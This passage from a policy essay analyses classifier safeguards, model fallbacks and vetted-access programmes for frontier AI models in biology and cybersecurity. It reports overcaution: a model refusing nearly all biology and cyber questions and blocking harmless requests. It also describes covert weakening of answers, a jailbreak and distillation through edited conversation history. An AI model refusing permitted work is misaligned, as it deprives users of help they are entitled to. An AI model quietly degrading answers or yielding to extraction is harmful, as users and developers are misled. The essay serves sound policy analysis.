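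Artificial Analysis, which compares models on a broad set of tasks, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of them. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the rate was about 35%. Vals AI, another evaluator, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions, and published two sets of scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have kept the foundation's secret questions for 30 days.

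The GPQA result gives context for the 5% figure, which is an average over all sessions. That average includes many people who never ask about science, so it can be low even if a biologist can hardly use the model. Similarly, an average score on a general exam hides the damage that unlearning does to boundary knowledge.

Testing without safeguards would measure what the model can do, but not how much of that capability the public can use. Evaluators need both measurements, and the second can change whenever Anthropic adjusts a classifier. An arrangement like OpenAI's with SecureBio lets outsiders make the first measurement, but only if the developer agrees to give them access.

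### From the August update to the November programmes

By August, people often joked about the over-blocking. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes one observer who said the model still refused to explain how babies are made. On August 7, Anthropic announced an update that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. To make the update, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts to comment, and retrained the classifier. People could then ask Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results or explain symptoms with far fewer interruptions.

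The drop in fallbacks is good evidence that the original filter had blocked a lot of harmless material. By itself, it is weak evidence of safety, because a classifier that never fired would also eliminate fallbacks. Anthropic reports checking that the new version still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology or drug development.

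Fable 5.1 followed in September. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, coding users could expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic now allowed the public model to look for software vulnerabilities, but still blocked it from writing exploits for them and from penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission). Defenders and attackers both need to find flaws, so the change allowed some dual-use work as well as reducing false alarms.

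Vetted users could apply to two programmes for Mythos 5.1. The Cyber Verification Program is for defensive security work, and the Life Sciences Verification Program is for professional research and development. Each relaxes the safeguards for its own field and leaves the others on. Anthropic developed the life-sciences programme with the US government, and only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at first.

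The November model, Fable 5.2, kept this structure. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* states that flagged cybersecurity questions still go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to Opus 5, although the newer Opus 5.5 was available. Benchmark results suggest that Opus 5.5 was too capable to serve as a fallback. Without safeguards, it scored 67.6% on a cybersecurity test, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, which had been released weeks earlier to vetted users.

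Anthropic therefore has to keep using older models as fallbacks, and honest users will notice a larger gap between the new model and its fallback with each release. It also has to restrict more of its models. Security teams now apply to the Cyber Verification Program for the full abilities of Opus 5.5 and the even cheaper Sonnet 5.5, as well as Mythos.

### OpenAI's trusted-access programmes

OpenAI has a similar arrangement. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that the company gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

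For biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted version of its services to select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI reviews their governance and safety, including biosafety and security controls. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as open to vetted individuals as well as organisations, so its programmes nominally serve a wider range of users. But OpenAI's emphasis on institutions has an advantage, because a university or company can supervise its staff, control its laboratories and lose its access if someone breaks the rules. Even an honest independent researcher can offer fewer such assurances.

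### The case for access control

Wybitul (2025) argues in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that whether a request is harmful can depend on who is asking and why, which the text may not reveal. A system that judges only the text will therefore refuse some honest users or help some attackers. Wybitul proposes sorting a model's answers into risk categories, such as advanced virology, and releasing each category only to people with suitable verified credentials.

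Under the threshold formula, a developer should block a virology request if one in 10,000 of the people who send it intends to misuse the answer, because that rate (0.01%) is above the 0.005% threshold. If only one in a million vetted scientists who send the same request intends harm, the developer should answer them. A better text classifier couldn't separate the two groups, because their requests are worded identically.

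The vetting has to be very reliable. Under the invented figures, if one attacker gets into a programme of 10,000 scientists, the rate is back to one in 10,000 and the developer should block the request again. Attackers also have more reason to apply than most people. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support biological weapons. A scientific career therefore doesn't prove that someone's purpose is harmless, and developers need to keep monitoring people after they pass the checks.

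Wybitul's paper is a conceptual proposal that doesn't test a working system, so its title overstates what it shows. It also suggests building the classifiers as small modules inside the main model, trained with gradient routing, because an external classifier may be too weak to interpret a stronger model's output. Switchable modules like GRAM's could eventually remove the knowledge itself from the version of the model that unvetted users can access.

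### The cost to researchers

These restrictions most hurt the people who could do the most good with the model. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that bind to chosen targets, an early step in developing many drugs. Outside laboratories found that nearly half the designs worked across 12 targets, compared with a typical rate of 10% to 15%. A biologist without access to Mythos doesn't get this benefit. OpenAI also concedes that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for beneficial research.

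Defenders of access control can reply that every alternative has drawbacks at least as serious. Filtering and unlearning also take the knowledge away from vetted scientists, and keeping the model private would have denied it to people in every other field. Anthropic estimates that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. Access rules are also easier to correct than weights, as the August update showed.

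That reply is convincing for a pharmaceutical company with a compliance department, but less so for a student, a small laboratory or a scientist outside the United States, who may wait much longer for access or never qualify. The system's fairness will depend largely on how quickly the programmes expand beyond the applicants who are easiest to check.

### Private gatekeeping

Access control also lets a company decide which research is legitimate, sometimes without users knowing. On June 10, 2026, Willison (2026) criticised safeguards that Anthropic had announced for some work on developing AI. The system would quietly make Fable 5 less effective, for example by altering the prompt or the model's internal activity, rather than switch to another model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Affected users can't appeal against a restriction they don't know about, and they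 may mistake the weakened answers for the model's best work.

Anthropic's terms already forbid using Claude to develop competing models, so restrictions on AI development and distillation protect its business as well as the public. The safety argument may still be sound, since a copied model could circulate without safeguards, but Anthropic shouldn't be the only judge of it.

Public rules are the natural remedy, and Anthropic asks for regulation that applies equally to all leading developers. But government involvement isn't enough by itself. In June, one government order, issued over a jailbreak whose results weaker models could match, led to everyone losing access within days of the launch. Researchers need published criteria, reasons for refusals and a way to appeal, whether a company or a public agency makes the decision.

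### Stolen weights and copied answers

The most serious weakness is that a thief who copied the weights would get all the dangerous knowledge without the classifiers, fallback or vetting.

Stealing the weights is much harder than writing a clever prompt. A developer could reduce the danger further by serving the public from weights without the dangerous knowledge and keeping the complete weights on a few well-guarded machines for vetted users. This would require a reliable way to make both versions, which researchers are trying to develop through work on removable modules.

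Distillation is a slower way to copy a hosted model, and it doesn't require breaking into anything. Anthropic says it often happens on an industrial scale, using thousands of fake accounts. With Fable 5.1, the company stopped new developer accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of the model's reasoning, which had been a known way to extract that reasoning.

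Access control probably limits what a copy trained only on a model's answers can learn. If the classifiers divert most questions on virology, a copy of Fable 5 would be trained on few of Fable's answers on the subject. The copy could still learn Fable's general scientific reasoning, and someone could then fine-tune it on published virology papers.
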